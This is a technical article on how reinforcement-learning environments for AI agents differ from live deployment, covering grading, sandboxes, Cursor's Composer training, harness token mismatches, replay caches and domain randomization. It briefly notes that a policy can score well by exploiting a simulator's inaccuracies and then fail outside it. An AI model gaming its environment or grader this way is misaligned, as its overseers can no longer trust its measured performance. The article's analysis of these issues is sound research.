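# The realism gap between AI agents' training environments and real deployment

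## What a training environment is and where it departs from real use

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. It calls a program, reads the result, and chooses its next call. Developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. Training takes place in simulated workplaces, such as a copied code repository, a made-up inbox or a clone of a spreadsheet program. The trained agent is then used on live systems, where nobody can reset the system after a mistake and there is usually no answer key. The realism gap consists of the differences between the two settings that change how the agent performs or behaves.

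The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building startups for the research institute Epoch AI. They found that mathematics and coding tasks came first, and that office work, such as filing reports, updating customer records and handling spreadsheets, is now a major area of growth.

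### The training loop

An environment consists of the actions an agent can take and everything that determines their effects (files, programs, services, rules). A task adds a starting state, an instruction and a grader. The grader is a program, or a second language model with a scoring guide, that gives each attempt a numerical score. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a code repository with its operating system and tools, the task is to fix a bug in a particular version of the code, and the grader runs the test suite. In another, the environment is an Excel clone, the task is to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the agent's table with a reference solution. People in the field use both terms loosely. One spreadsheet clone may have hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

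Training repeats four steps:

1. Software puts the environment into the task's starting state and gives the model the instruction.
2. The model acts, reads the result and acts again until it finishes or runs out of steps. One complete attempt is a rollout.
3. The grader scores the rollout, often with a plain 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the choices made in high-scoring rollouts become more likely.

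The last step matters most for what follows, and a small calculation makes it concrete. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the algorithms that Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe, runs a group of rollouts on the same task and gives each one an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If the model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the successful sequences of actions more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave the rule of thumb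 that a usable task needs at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

The formula does not account for luck. If a calendar server happened to respond quickly during two attempts and hang during the other six, the update would reinforce whatever the agent did in the two fast attempts.

### Why the environments are clean

One reason to build environments that start from the same state every time is to remove luck from the agent's reward. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), each environment is a set of app databases that respond deterministically, so the starting database and the agent's actions determine everything that happens. Any difference in reward between two rollouts with the same starting database therefore comes from the agent's choices.

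Training also requires many copies of an environment, because a group of 64 rollouts needs 64 copies of the same calendar and training covers many tasks at once. Developers therefore run each rollout in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system that they can reset or throw away. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, OpenEnv, an open-source framework from Meta's PyTorch team, gives environments a standard interface for this, in which reset() restores the starting state and step() carries out an action.

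Training on a live system can also do damage. If a model fails in 98% of its attempts, some of those failures would delete records or send mail to strangers. Li and colleagues list cost, safety and privacy among the reasons to avoid real systems, and add that real environments are irreproducible. Some developers avoid even copying the services and use mocked tools, which return scripted or generated replies. *ParaAgent* (2026) collected descriptions of 50,011 real tool interfaces and trained a language model on 241,949 recorded requests and responses to simulate the tools. A set of rules first checks that the tool exists and that the agent has supplied the required parameters. A mocked tool like this can return a plausible confirmation of a calendar entry even though no calendar exists.

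A grading program can only check an outcome that somebody has specified beforehand. *WorkBench* (2024), an early office benchmark, gives every task a single unambiguous outcome, which is the correct final state of its databases. It leaves out real services such as Gmail because they require authentication and change over time. Automatic grading can also add requirements that no office has. In the *Scaling Laws* environments, an agent fails if it makes all the right changes but never calls a tool named complete_task.

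### Moving one meeting, twice

WorkBench has the kinds of data and tools an agent would need for an instruction like "Move my Thursday call with Maria Lopez to Friday at ten." According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the sandbox holds a calendar of 300 events, an inbox of 500 emails, a database of 200 customers, a project board and a table of website analytics, with 26 tools for reading and changing them. Templates generate its 690 tasks. To move the call, an agent would look up the customer, find the event and change its start time. The grader would then compare the databases with the expected state.

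Under ordinary office conditions (this is an illustration, not a recorded case) the same errand can depart from that at every step:

| Step | In the sandbox | In a live company |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | The sentence names one person, one day and one hour | The message reads "can we push Maria to Fri?" and omits the time zone |
| Finding the customer | One record matches | Two Marias match, and one record is out of date |
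| Checking the calendar | Nothing changes except through the agent | A colleague books Friday at ten while the agent is still reading |
| Making the change | The update succeeds at once | The login expires, or the call times out and leaves it unclear whether the update went through |
| Telling the customer | The invitation is a row in a database | The customer receives it and may decline, or propose Monday |
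| Judging the result | A program compares the databases with the expected state | The employee glances at the calendar, and an error may surface only on Friday |
| After a mistake | A reset restores everything | Someone apologises and sends a second invitation |

Builders can add some of the features in the right-hand column to a sandbox. OpenEnv's Calendar Gym, contributed by the company Turing, includes access control lists (rules about who may see or change which calendar) and coordination between several agents. It still runs behind the same interface, and Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment* gives instructions for starting it as a disposable container on an ordinary computer. The difference in the judging row is harder to remove, because theTLS sandbox's correct end state was written down before the agent began, and nobody had done that for the company.

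### A framework from robotics

Robotics researchers train machines in simulators and have a mathematical description of what goes wrong afterwards. It begins with a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, a transition rule determines the next state, and a reward function scores what happened. In most realistic versions the agent never sees the full state, only an observation of part of it. Training takes place in a simulated process, M_s, and deployment in a real one, M_r. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap for a given policy as

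G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ_s and ψ_r are the same performance measure taken in the simulator and in reality. An agent that completes 90% of its errands in the sandbox and 70% in the company has a gap of 20 points.

The definition requires the same measure in the sandbox and in live use, which is difficult for office work. In the sandbox, a program with access to the expected end state computes the score. Scoring live work requires either paying people to judge it or using a proxy, such as the number of complaints.

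In June 2026 Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, proposed using the same description for language-model agents. Theirs is a position paper, and its main claim is that people who study unreliable agents are rediscovering a known problem piece by piece. They sort the causes of the gap into four channels:

- Observation, or what the agent reads. A user's typing error turns up in the name of a tool that does not exist, and the software that routes the calls crashes.
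- Action, or what the agent can do. Two servers offer tools with the same name, and the agent software freezes.
- Transition, or what happens after an action. A tool responds slowly, and a client with no time limit waits indefinitely.
- Reward, or what counts as success. Training scores only the correctness of the result, so the agent has no reason to prefer a cheap, fast tool to a slow one that charges per call.

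In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gathered real bug reports from the public code repositories of agent frameworks, including reports of typing errors, duplicate names and endless waits. They then altered 199 clean tool-use problems in 22 ways and tested 21 models. Typing errors and rewordings reduced accuracy by less than 5%, errors after the first tool call by roughly 30%, and misleading information about which tool is cheaper or faster by roughly 40%.

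The ranking of channels by those percentages is less certain than it appears. The benchmark makes the first tool call fail in every transition test, so the 30% measures how badly agents cope with an error once it occurs, not how often errors occur in production. The models were also small by 2026 standards (up to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini). And the "reward" disturbances are text in the tool descriptions, which the agent reads, so they could equally be classed as observation disturbances.

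*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) seems to report the reverse, with "tool-output/observation" disturbances as the main bottleneck across seven models. Much of the conflict may come from how the two papers label disturbances. The *ToolRobustBench* category covers what tools return, whereas Zhou and colleagues' observation tests alter the user's request and the tool descriptions, and they count a garbled tool reply as a transition error. Under either set of labels, agents handle odd requests better than odd tool responses. The channels are a good checklist of places to look for problems, but a rather imprecise way to attribute failures.

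*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) makes a distinction that the single number G(π) does not show. It uses "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments and "performance gap" for the difference in one policy's results. A policy that tolerates the differences between environments can transfer well from a crude simulator, and the paper stresses that exact replication is neither achievable in practice nor necessary. A policy can also do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, and then fail outside it.

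### Tool calls in Chinese

Liu and colleagues' worked example of an observation gap comes from *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026), which translated questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but left the tools in English. The leaderboard is a standard test in which a model must pick the right tool and fill in its parameters. A call counted as correct only if the tool name, parameter names and parameter values all matched the answer key exactly.

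The error rates, as Liu and colleagues tabulate them:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo | Gap, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% | 15.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% | 33.5 points |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% | 36.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% | 39.5 points |
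| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% | 41.0 points |

Measured by accuracy, GPT-5 has ψ_s = 86.5% and ψ_r = 71.5%, so G(π) = 15 percentage points, the smallest gap of the five.

The models mostly understood the Chinese questions. Their typical error was to choose the right tool but copy a value from the question, such as a city name, in Chinese characters when the tool expected "New York". When Luo and colleagues translated the sentence but left those key words in English, several models, including GPT-5, made fewer of these errors, and some did as well as with fully English questions. With Igbo questions, the models copied few Igbo words into the tool calls, and a larger share of their errors were real misunderstandings. The lower error rates for Igbo therefore do not mean that the models know Igbo better than Chinese.

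The researchers tried telling the models to write all values in English, translating the question beforehand, and translating the values afterwards. These simple fixes helped, but none brought accuracy back to the English level. Some of the remaining gap came from the grading. The translators could use the equivalent of "a large bed" for "queen-size bed" if the language had no closer term. A model that answered "large bed" still failed, although a real furniture shop's search tool might well have handled that answer.

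The comparison also uses only benchmark scores, with English standing in for the training environment and Chinese for deployment, and includes no measurements from a live service. The 15-point difference therefore shows that an ordinary change in what users type can double a good model's error rate under strict matching, but it is a poor estimate of what a Chinese customer would experience. Training also seems able to reduce the weakness. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples, substantially improved both the language of the values and the accuracy of the calls. The language of the tool descriptions can cause problems too. In *SEATauBench* (2026), the mean success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.55 as the descriptions went from English only to a mixture of five languages.

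The theory and two of its main pieces of evidence come from overlapping teams, which is a reason for caution about the whole framework. Hua Wei of Arizona State University co-authored the robotics survey, the position paper, AgentRobustBench and the language study.

### Where the comparison with robots fails

A robot simulator approximates physics. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators that treat flexible parts as rigid, assume that motors respond instantly and rarely model the battery. Even careful modeling leaves some errors of this kind. Software, by contrast, can be copied exactly. A test suite in a container can run the same code as on a developer's laptop, and a company can restore a backup of its own customer database into a sandbox. The copied component then follows the same transition rules in the simulation as in real use.

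The people who build environments often lack the code of the commercial products they imitate, so they copy them from the outside. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", which means letting an AI model write the program with little inspection. The product's owner could solve this problem, since it comes from limited access and effort.

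People are also hard to simulate. In robotics, Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans usually follow preset motions with basic reactions, and that a policy may exploit the simulation's incorrect assumptions. Builders of agent environments use language models to play the users, and these simulated users behave measurably differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 simulated ones on the same benchmark and finds that the simulated users create an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, finds that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse than they were on the hardest ones. G(π) is then positive for some tasks and negative for others, so its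 average could be near zero even if the simulator is wrong on nearly every task.

An organisation also has context that no backup contains, such as who may overrule whom, what the customer was promised by phone, and which meetings it would be rude to move. A sandbox can reproduce the calendar software exactly and still leave all of that out.

Researchers and developers draw four different conclusions from this. Some would copy production as closely as they can, including its faults and permissions, arguing that an agent learns to handle only what its environment contains. Others would train on many varied simulations, none especially faithful, so that the real system looks like one more variant (roboticists call this domain randomization). A third group doesn't expect any simulation to reproduce how real users react, and wants agents to keep learning from real users after release. A fourth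 group thinks the problem is the grader. Agents practise the work that a machine can check, so this group would expand the range of work that can be checked.

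## The view that environments should copy production closely

Reinforcement learning adjusts how a model acts in the situations that come up during training. An agent picks each action on the basis of what it has in front of it, which includes its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and its earlier calls with their results. In the notation of the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the agent samples action a_i from

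π(a_i | x, a_1, y_1, …, a_{i−1}, y_{i−1})

where x is the task and each y is a tool's response. If the product formats search results differently from the training environment, or cuts off long outputs at another point, the agent has to act on histories for which it never received a reward. It may cope anyway, but the developer has no particular reason to count on it.

A developer who simplifies the environment has to guess which details the agent can do without, and may not discover a wrong guess until after release. Copying production removes most of this guessing. It also lets the agent practise with features unique to the product and gives it fewer signs that it is in a simulation.

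Lee Robinson of Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gave an example in AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, a 2025 conference talk. Cursor trained its model, Composer, with the agent's real semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning instead of exact text, so that the model could learn when to use it. On a test of questions about codebases, Composer scored 23.5% higher (in relative terms) with the tool than without it. This is weaker evidence for fidelity than it sounds, because nearly every model did better with the tool. Robinson did not report the comparison that would settle the question, which is with a Composer trained on a mocked search tool.

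### How Cursor built its copy

Cursor is well placed to copy production because it owns the product. Its Composer 2 model, released in March 2026, is based on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model. Cursor trained that model further on code and then by reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

The copy begins with the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompt, tools and memory and executes its actions. Simple tools, such as those for reading and editing files, run inside the sandbox. Semantic search needs outside services, so Cursor keeps a second, "shadow" deployment of its production backend for training. The agent then gets responses from the same code that serves customers, and nobody has to write an imitation of the tool.

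Each rollout gets its own virtual machine, which can run a full development environment, including a browser and a graphical desktop. These machines run on Anyrun, the platform that also runs Cursor's cloud agents for customers. Cursor had already adapted its customer infrastructure for the first Composer, whose training needed hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Anyrun can save and duplicate a machine's files and memory, so many rollouts can start from an identical state.

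An agent in training should be able to reach the internet without doing damage there, so Cursor sends all its traffic through a filter that enforces rules about requests and removes sensitive headers. Cursor redirects the traffic at a lower level than usual, so the connection looks ordinary from inside the machine. The usual method is to change the machine's settings, which would make it differ from a user's.

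The machine also needs contents, which for a coding agent means a repository with working dependencies and tests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT Team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes using two agents to prepare these. One agent writes a script that installs a real repository's dependencies and runs its tests. The other runs the script in a clean sandbox and accepts the result only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and they give the same outcomes on repeated runs. With templates and a library of past successes, the share of repositories the team could build this way rose from 16.5% to 57.2%. The repositories that could not be built presumably include many of the awkward ones a working programmer would meet, so even a collection of real repositories leans towards the tidy ones.

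Finally, the tasks should resemble what users ask for. Cursor chose a mix that reflects the most common uses of its product, including some that popular coding benchmarks leave out. Besides changing code, people use the agent to answer questions, write plans, sort out version-control problems and watch long-running jobs. Later in training Cursor increased the share of difficult tasks, so the mix didn't stay proportional to real use.

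Cursor also deliberately departs from production in a few places. Some training tools check their arguments more strictly than the product does, to teach precision, and some tools are absent. The team also sometimes added rewards to correct bad habits that the model developed during training despite the realistic environment, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using the terminal for everything.

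### The CursorBench results

To measure progress, Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions with the agent. The median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks in the comparison, but the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. In one task, the user reports that a scoring job fails with an error even though its second and third attempts succeeded. To find the cause, a bug in the tool that translates the code before it runs, the agent has to compare the code with production logs full of unrelated warnings.

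Where a cell has two scores, the first comes from Cursor's harness and the second from the model's own developer:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 (the starting model) | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 / 73.0 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 / 50.8 | 47.9 | 61.7 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Composer 2 gained 25.3 points over Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, the test closest to its training, and 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug fixes. But the second gain is only 0.7 points when measured against the score Kimi's developers reported. Kimi may have lost about eight points by working in an unfamiliar harness, and much of what Composer 2 learned for this benchmark may have been how to work in Cursor's. That would be rather good evidence for the view. However, the two Kimi scores may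 also have been produced under settings that differed in other ways, and an unfamiliar harness isn't always a handicap. GLM-5, another open model, scored 3.4 points higher on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness than in its developer's figures.

The larger difficulty is that Composer 2 combined a faithful environment with extra training on code and a new task mix, and the report contains no run in which only the environment was cruder. Cursor also wrote the benchmark and ran the tests. Some outside evidence supports the recipe as a whole. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe and ranked third on the Coding Agent Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement partly to more complex training environments, along with harder tasks and new learning methods.

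### Training inside other companies' coding tools

Developers can train a model inside popular products they don't own. In *KAT-Coder Technical Report*, Zhan, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran early versions of Kuaishou's coding model in Claude Code, Cline, Roo Code and CodeFlicker, and used the resulting sessions as worked examples. They found these sessions harder to learn from than the short, linear ones that research tools produce. The model had dozens of tools to choose from and made many faulty calls, so the team left those calls in the history but excluded them from the training signal. The products also shortened the agent's context or switched the agent between planning and coding, so the team cut each session at those points and trained on the pieces separately.

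For the next version, the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more general method. The coding tool runs unmodified in a sandbox, and a proxy intercepts its requests to a language model and sends them to the model in training. The method works with any tool that calls a model over the network, once the address and password the tool uses are changed.

Intercepting the traffic yields a log of text, but training needs the exact tokens, the words and word fragments that the model read and wrote. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "timeout" as "time" and "out", and the software that later reads the log might turn it into a single token that the model never produced. In sessions of about 200 turns, the KwaiKAT Team found this kind of mismatch in roughly 40% of samples.

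A small difference like this matters because of how training algorithms weigh each token. PPO, the algorithm that the team uses, computes the ratio

r_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π′(a_t | s_t)

where π′ is the model that produced the rollout, π_θ is the model during the update, and s_t is the history before token a_t. At the start of an update the two models are identical and the ratio should be 1. Suppose the model chose a token with probability 0.5, but the trainer reads a slightly different history and computes 0.05. The ratio is then 0.1, as if the model had already changed drastically.

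Production harnesses create larger discrepancies than stray token boundaries:

- In memory compaction, the harness asks a model to summarise a long session and continues from the summary. A trainer that reconstructs the full transcript then credits later actions to text that the agent no longer had. The summary request also appears in the log as if it were one of the agent's own steps.
- After a retry, the log may contain two versions of a turn. If the harness repaired a malformed tool call, the log contains a call that the model never wrote, which *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists among the errors that its token records prevent.
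- A sub-agent is a helper with its own instructions and history. If the trainer treats the log as one conversation, it attributes the helper's output to the main agent.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this for KCoder, a production coding agent, in *Train What You Deploy*. An adapter between KCoder and the model passes on exact tokens and records every token the model returns, with its probability. When KCoder sends the history back with its next request, the adapter compares that history with its record. If the two match, the model's output counts for training. If KCoder has rewritten the latest reply, that reply stays in the history but earns no reward or penalty. If the histories differ earlier than that, the adapter starts a new branch. It rejects requests whose origin it can't establish.

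Li, Liu and colleagues compared the update from verified tokens with the update from the full logged response. The cosine between them was 0.076, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, and the update from the full response was 2.78 times as large. Using only verified tokens therefore changes almost completely what the model learns from a step. It is less clear whether this produces a better agent, because the paper's headline gain of 3.0 points comes from comparing two training algorithms that both use verified tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues also say the gain is smaller than the noise of a 100-task test.

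To keep the record clean, KCoder's training mode switches off compaction, session memory and automatic retries, and a session that outgrows the context ends in an error. This is an awkward compromise, because the model trains on exact tokens but from a reduced version of the product. Cursor's approach to compaction seems to fit the view better. Composer 2 writes its own summaries during training. Every token in the session, summaries included, receives the final reward, so summaries that lose something important become less likely.

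### Recordings and working copies

A sandbox can hold a repository but not a company's mail provider or payment service. The easiest substitute is to record the service's responses and play them back. *MTA-Agent* (2026) does this for a web-search agent by storing responses from earlier rollouts and looking them up by request. This works well enough for reading, because opening a web page doesn't change it.

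Replaying recordings of production fails when the agent can change things. Suppose a recording shows an employee using a calendar. She looked up Maria's call, moved it to Friday at ten, and received a confirmation. An agent in training sensibly checks first whether Friday at ten is free, but the employee never did, so the recording contains no response to that check. The environment can return an error, which punishes the agent for checking, or make up a reply. *CacheRL* (2026) searches its stored results in three tiers and uses a fallback when no stored result matches the request. The fallback keeps the rollout going, but it can't supply what the real calendar would have returned.

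Even a request that is in the recording can get a wrong answer. If the agent moves a different meeting and then lists Friday's appointments, the stored list shows Friday as it was in the employee's session. Tool calls both read and change the state of a sandbox, as *TVCACHE* (2026) notes, so the right response depends on everything the agent has done so far. *Belayer* (2026), a system for resuming interrupted training, expresses the requirement as

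P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k)

Continuing a rollout from a given step requires its log, files and running programs as they were at that step. A recording of responses contains only the log, so it can't continue a rollout that departs from what was recorded. This happens constantly in reinforcement learning, which learns by comparing different attempts at the same task.

Recorded actions are more useful than recorded responses. For coding tasks, *MemGym* (2026) replays an earlier agent's commands in a real container up to a chosen step, and a new agent continues from there. Because the container is real, it can respond to commands that nobody has tried before.

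Services therefore need working copies that keep their own state. The KwaiKAT Team generates them from the published descriptions of tools in the OpenClaw agent community. Software extracts each tool's functions, parameters and restrictions, then builds a small service that runs in a container and starts with invented data. Generation succeeds more than 90% of the time. A copy like this can handle the extra calendar check if the description covers it. Real services also have undocumented behaviour, which this method cannot capture.

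### Buggy and outdated copies

Some early copies lacked functions that the tasks required, or held data that contradicted the recorded sessions, so the team added three stages of checks to catch these errors. Its coding sandboxes caused more serious problems. The team had long blamed slow progress on the training algorithm when an audit found that about 16% of early rollouts contained at least one sandbox failure. In the worst cases, one fault gave the agent blank tool responses for about 40 steps. Wrong system settings corrupted the grader's verdict on 6–7% of samples.

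In the earlier GRPO example of two successes in eight attempts, each success had an advantage of about +1.73. If the grader wrongly passes a third attempt, all three get about +1.29, so training reinforces the failed attempt as strongly as the two good ones. After repairs cut the sandbox error rate to below 2%, training collapses became about a tenth as common. This is good evidence that faulty environments ruin training, but only indirect evidence that agents learn particular bugs and carry them into real use, which the team did not test. The problem is not limited to one company. Li, Liu and colleagues found that 6.9% of the tasks in a public collection were invalid, mostly because they failed their own starting checks.

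Copies of production also go out of date. *Beyond Training* (2025), a system that replays recorded actions on phones, has to return to live planning when an app update makes a recording fail. It uses its recordings to save work after release, but a training copy would go out of date for the same reason. Cursor largely avoids this problem for its own tools because training and product share their code, although a later redesign would still be new to the model. Users' needs change too. The median task in the third version of CursorBench is more than twice the size of the original's, and Cursor's developers now give agents more long-running commands and data analysis. Cursor aims to make its simulations as faithful as possible and still supplements them with training on live users.

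Copying one product closely can also hurt a model's performance in others. The KwaiKAT Team reports that a model trained in a single harness comes to depend on its conventions. The model makes more formatting errors when the tool-call format changes, does worse when the history has a different layout, and plans poorly without the original harness's prompts to reflect. The team gives no figures for these effects, but to reduce them it trained in several production harnesses at once, an approach it describes as a form of domain randomization.

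## The view that many varied environments matter more than faithful ones

The case for varied environments extends the KwaiKAT Team's worry about training in a single harness to everything an agent deals with. Every copy of production differs from the original somewhere, the original keeps changing, and many agents work with software their developers have never seen. A developer who trains an agent on one faithful calendar can't tell whether it has learned to manage calendars or only to operate that one. If the agent practises on a hundred calendars with different tool names, rules and error messages, memorising one is of little use. It has to read the tool descriptions and check the results of its actions. These habits should carry over to a real company's calendar, since it is another variant.

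Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* that language models at the time did very well in mathematics and programming contests, which are hard problems in simple settings, but struggled with easy errands in messy settings such as office work. Each step of an errand needs little reasoning, so they argue that agents lack experience with many tools and odd cases. Building enough environments by hand to provide that experience would take too much work.

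### Randomizing tools, requests and errors

One way to add variety is to alter existing environments at random. Roboticists vary a simulator's textures, masses, friction and sensor noise during training, so that the robot is less likely to meet unfamiliar conditions in the real world. Zhou and colleagues cite as one early example a 2017 paper by Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine, subtitled "Real single-image flight without a single real image". A 2019 project that trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube widened the range of simulated conditions as the robot improved.

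Ordinary training looks for the policy that performs best in one simulator. Domain randomization looks for the policy π that maximises

E_{ξ∼P}[ψ_ξ(π)]

where ξ is a list of simulator settings, P is the distribution from which the developer draws them, and ψ_ξ(π) is the policy's performance under those settings. The agent doesn't know ξ. It needs one way of acting that works under most settings, or it has to work out from its observations which variant it is in.

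For software agents the settings are mostly text. Applied to the errand of moving Maria's call, the disturbances in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark would look roughly like this:

| Channel | What the developer varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors; rewordings of the request or the tool descriptions | "Mvoe my Thursday call with Maria" |
| Action | Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | Two tools named update_event, one with the wrong parameters |
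| Reward | Names and descriptions that mislead about cost or speed | A tool whose name ends in _Fast has a description that lists a higher cost |
| Transition | Timeouts, rate limits, login and server errors, garbled replies | The first attempt returns "Tool execution timed out" |

Some variants also shorten the correct tool's name, and these caused the largest drops among the reward disturbances. In their position paper, Liu and colleagues suggest varying how often tools time out and sending replies that break off partway.

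Zhou and colleagues tested whether practice with such disturbances helps. They took a public recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter model to call tools and replaced its 4,000 clean problems with disturbed ones. They edited the problems beforehand so that all the model's attempts at a problem faced the same disturbance. Otherwise, GRPO would have rewarded the model for drawing an easy variant. They left transition errors out of training to see whether robustness would spread to them.

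The accuracies below come from subtracting each reported drop from the clean score:

| Test problems | Before tool training | Clean training | Randomized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Observation | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Action | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Reward | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Transition | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Randomized training didn't hurt performance on clean problems, and it helped most on problems with misleading costs. It gave no extra benefit on problems with duplicate tools, even though the agent had trained on them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model this small can't tell such tools apart, however it is trained.

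The transition row surprised them, since the agent had never encountered a runtime error in training. They attribute the gain to persistence. After clean training, the model gave up without another tool call in 380 of its 808 failures, compared with about 240 of 702 after randomized training. But the model recovered from 37.1% of errors before any tool training, and clean training seems to have lowered this to 32.3%. If so, about half of the advantage of randomized training comes from avoiding this harm. A version that learned from clean worked examples recovered only about 2% of the time. All the tests derive from 199 problems, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the 2% is hard to explain that way. Training in an environment where tools always work may well teach an agent not to expect errors.

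Another experiment bears more directly on whether reality can be "one more variant". The team trained a model on observation and action disturbances only, then tested it on misleading costs. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size included misleading costs, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training without misleading costs therefore produced a bit more than a third of the gain that training with them did. That fraction is very rough because it comes from one small model making single requests, but it suggests that variety helps much less with unforeseen problems than with foreseen ones.

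### Language models that play the environment

Random edits still need an environment to start from. A language model can instead play the environment itself. Where a program would compute each reply from a stored state, the model generates it from text:

o_t ∼ p(o | d, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}, a_t)

where d describes the tools, their rules and the format of their replies. There is no database behind the replies, so the history of the session has to serve as the state.

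In Simia-RL, Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning system, OpenAI's o4-mini simulates the environment. Its prompt contains the tool specifications, the reply format, one example session and everything that has happened so far in the current session. In one airline task, the agent looks up a customer. The example session contains no such lookup, so the simulator makes up an email address, a birth date and a credit card that fit the reservation details it already has. Its later replies have to agree with this profile. The simulator would also answer an agent that checks whether Friday at ten is free, which a recording of production could not do.

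When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, o4-mini grades the session 1 for success or 0 for failure. A program can't check this grade because there is no final database to compare with the correct one.

The companion method, Simia-SFT, produces example sessions for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5 or o4-mini is given a real session from a benchmark environment as an example and writes a new one in a single pass, including the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies. Fixed rules then repair broken formatting and discard sessions that call nonexistent tools. Li and colleagues expanded about 5,000 customer-service sessions into 90,000, 668 sessions of web and command-line work into 15,000, and 76 office sessions into 30,000.

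| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | Trained on the original sessions | Trained on the simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline and retail customer service) | Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| OfficeBench (work across two or three applications) | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 |
| AgentBench (three of its parts) | Qwen3-8B | 32.8 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

With equal numbers of sessions, models trained on the simulated sessions did about as well as those trained on the originals on OfficeBench and AgentBench, and better on τ²-Bench. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from quantity. These results are weaker evidence for the value of varied environments, because the simulated sessions used the same tools and rules as the tests. The trained models may also have picked up some of GPT-5's and o4-mini's skill at the tasks.

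Reinforcement learning added less. On τ²-Bench, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.3 to 51.0. On OfficeBench, training with o4-mini simulating the environment raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 57.8 to 64.7 on two-application tasks and from 27.3 to 34.5 on three-application tasks. Training in the benchmark's own environment produced scores of 60.8 and 28.6. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator's more helpful error messages. When a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, for example, o4-mini's message identified the conflict, while the original environment returned a fixed failure notice. This is plausible, but the scores look like fractions of about 50 tasks per group, which would make the advantage two or three tasks in each.

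All of these tests ran in the benchmarks' own code, without any live services. In τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 simulated the customers, a method that has its own problems. The tests show that training in one simulation can help in another.

### Testing on the actual tools

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTM*, did test agents on the tools they had simulated. GTM (Generalist Tool Model) is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that imitates tools from their descriptions. It learned from generated calls and replies for more than 20,000 tools, including faulty calls paired with matching error messages.

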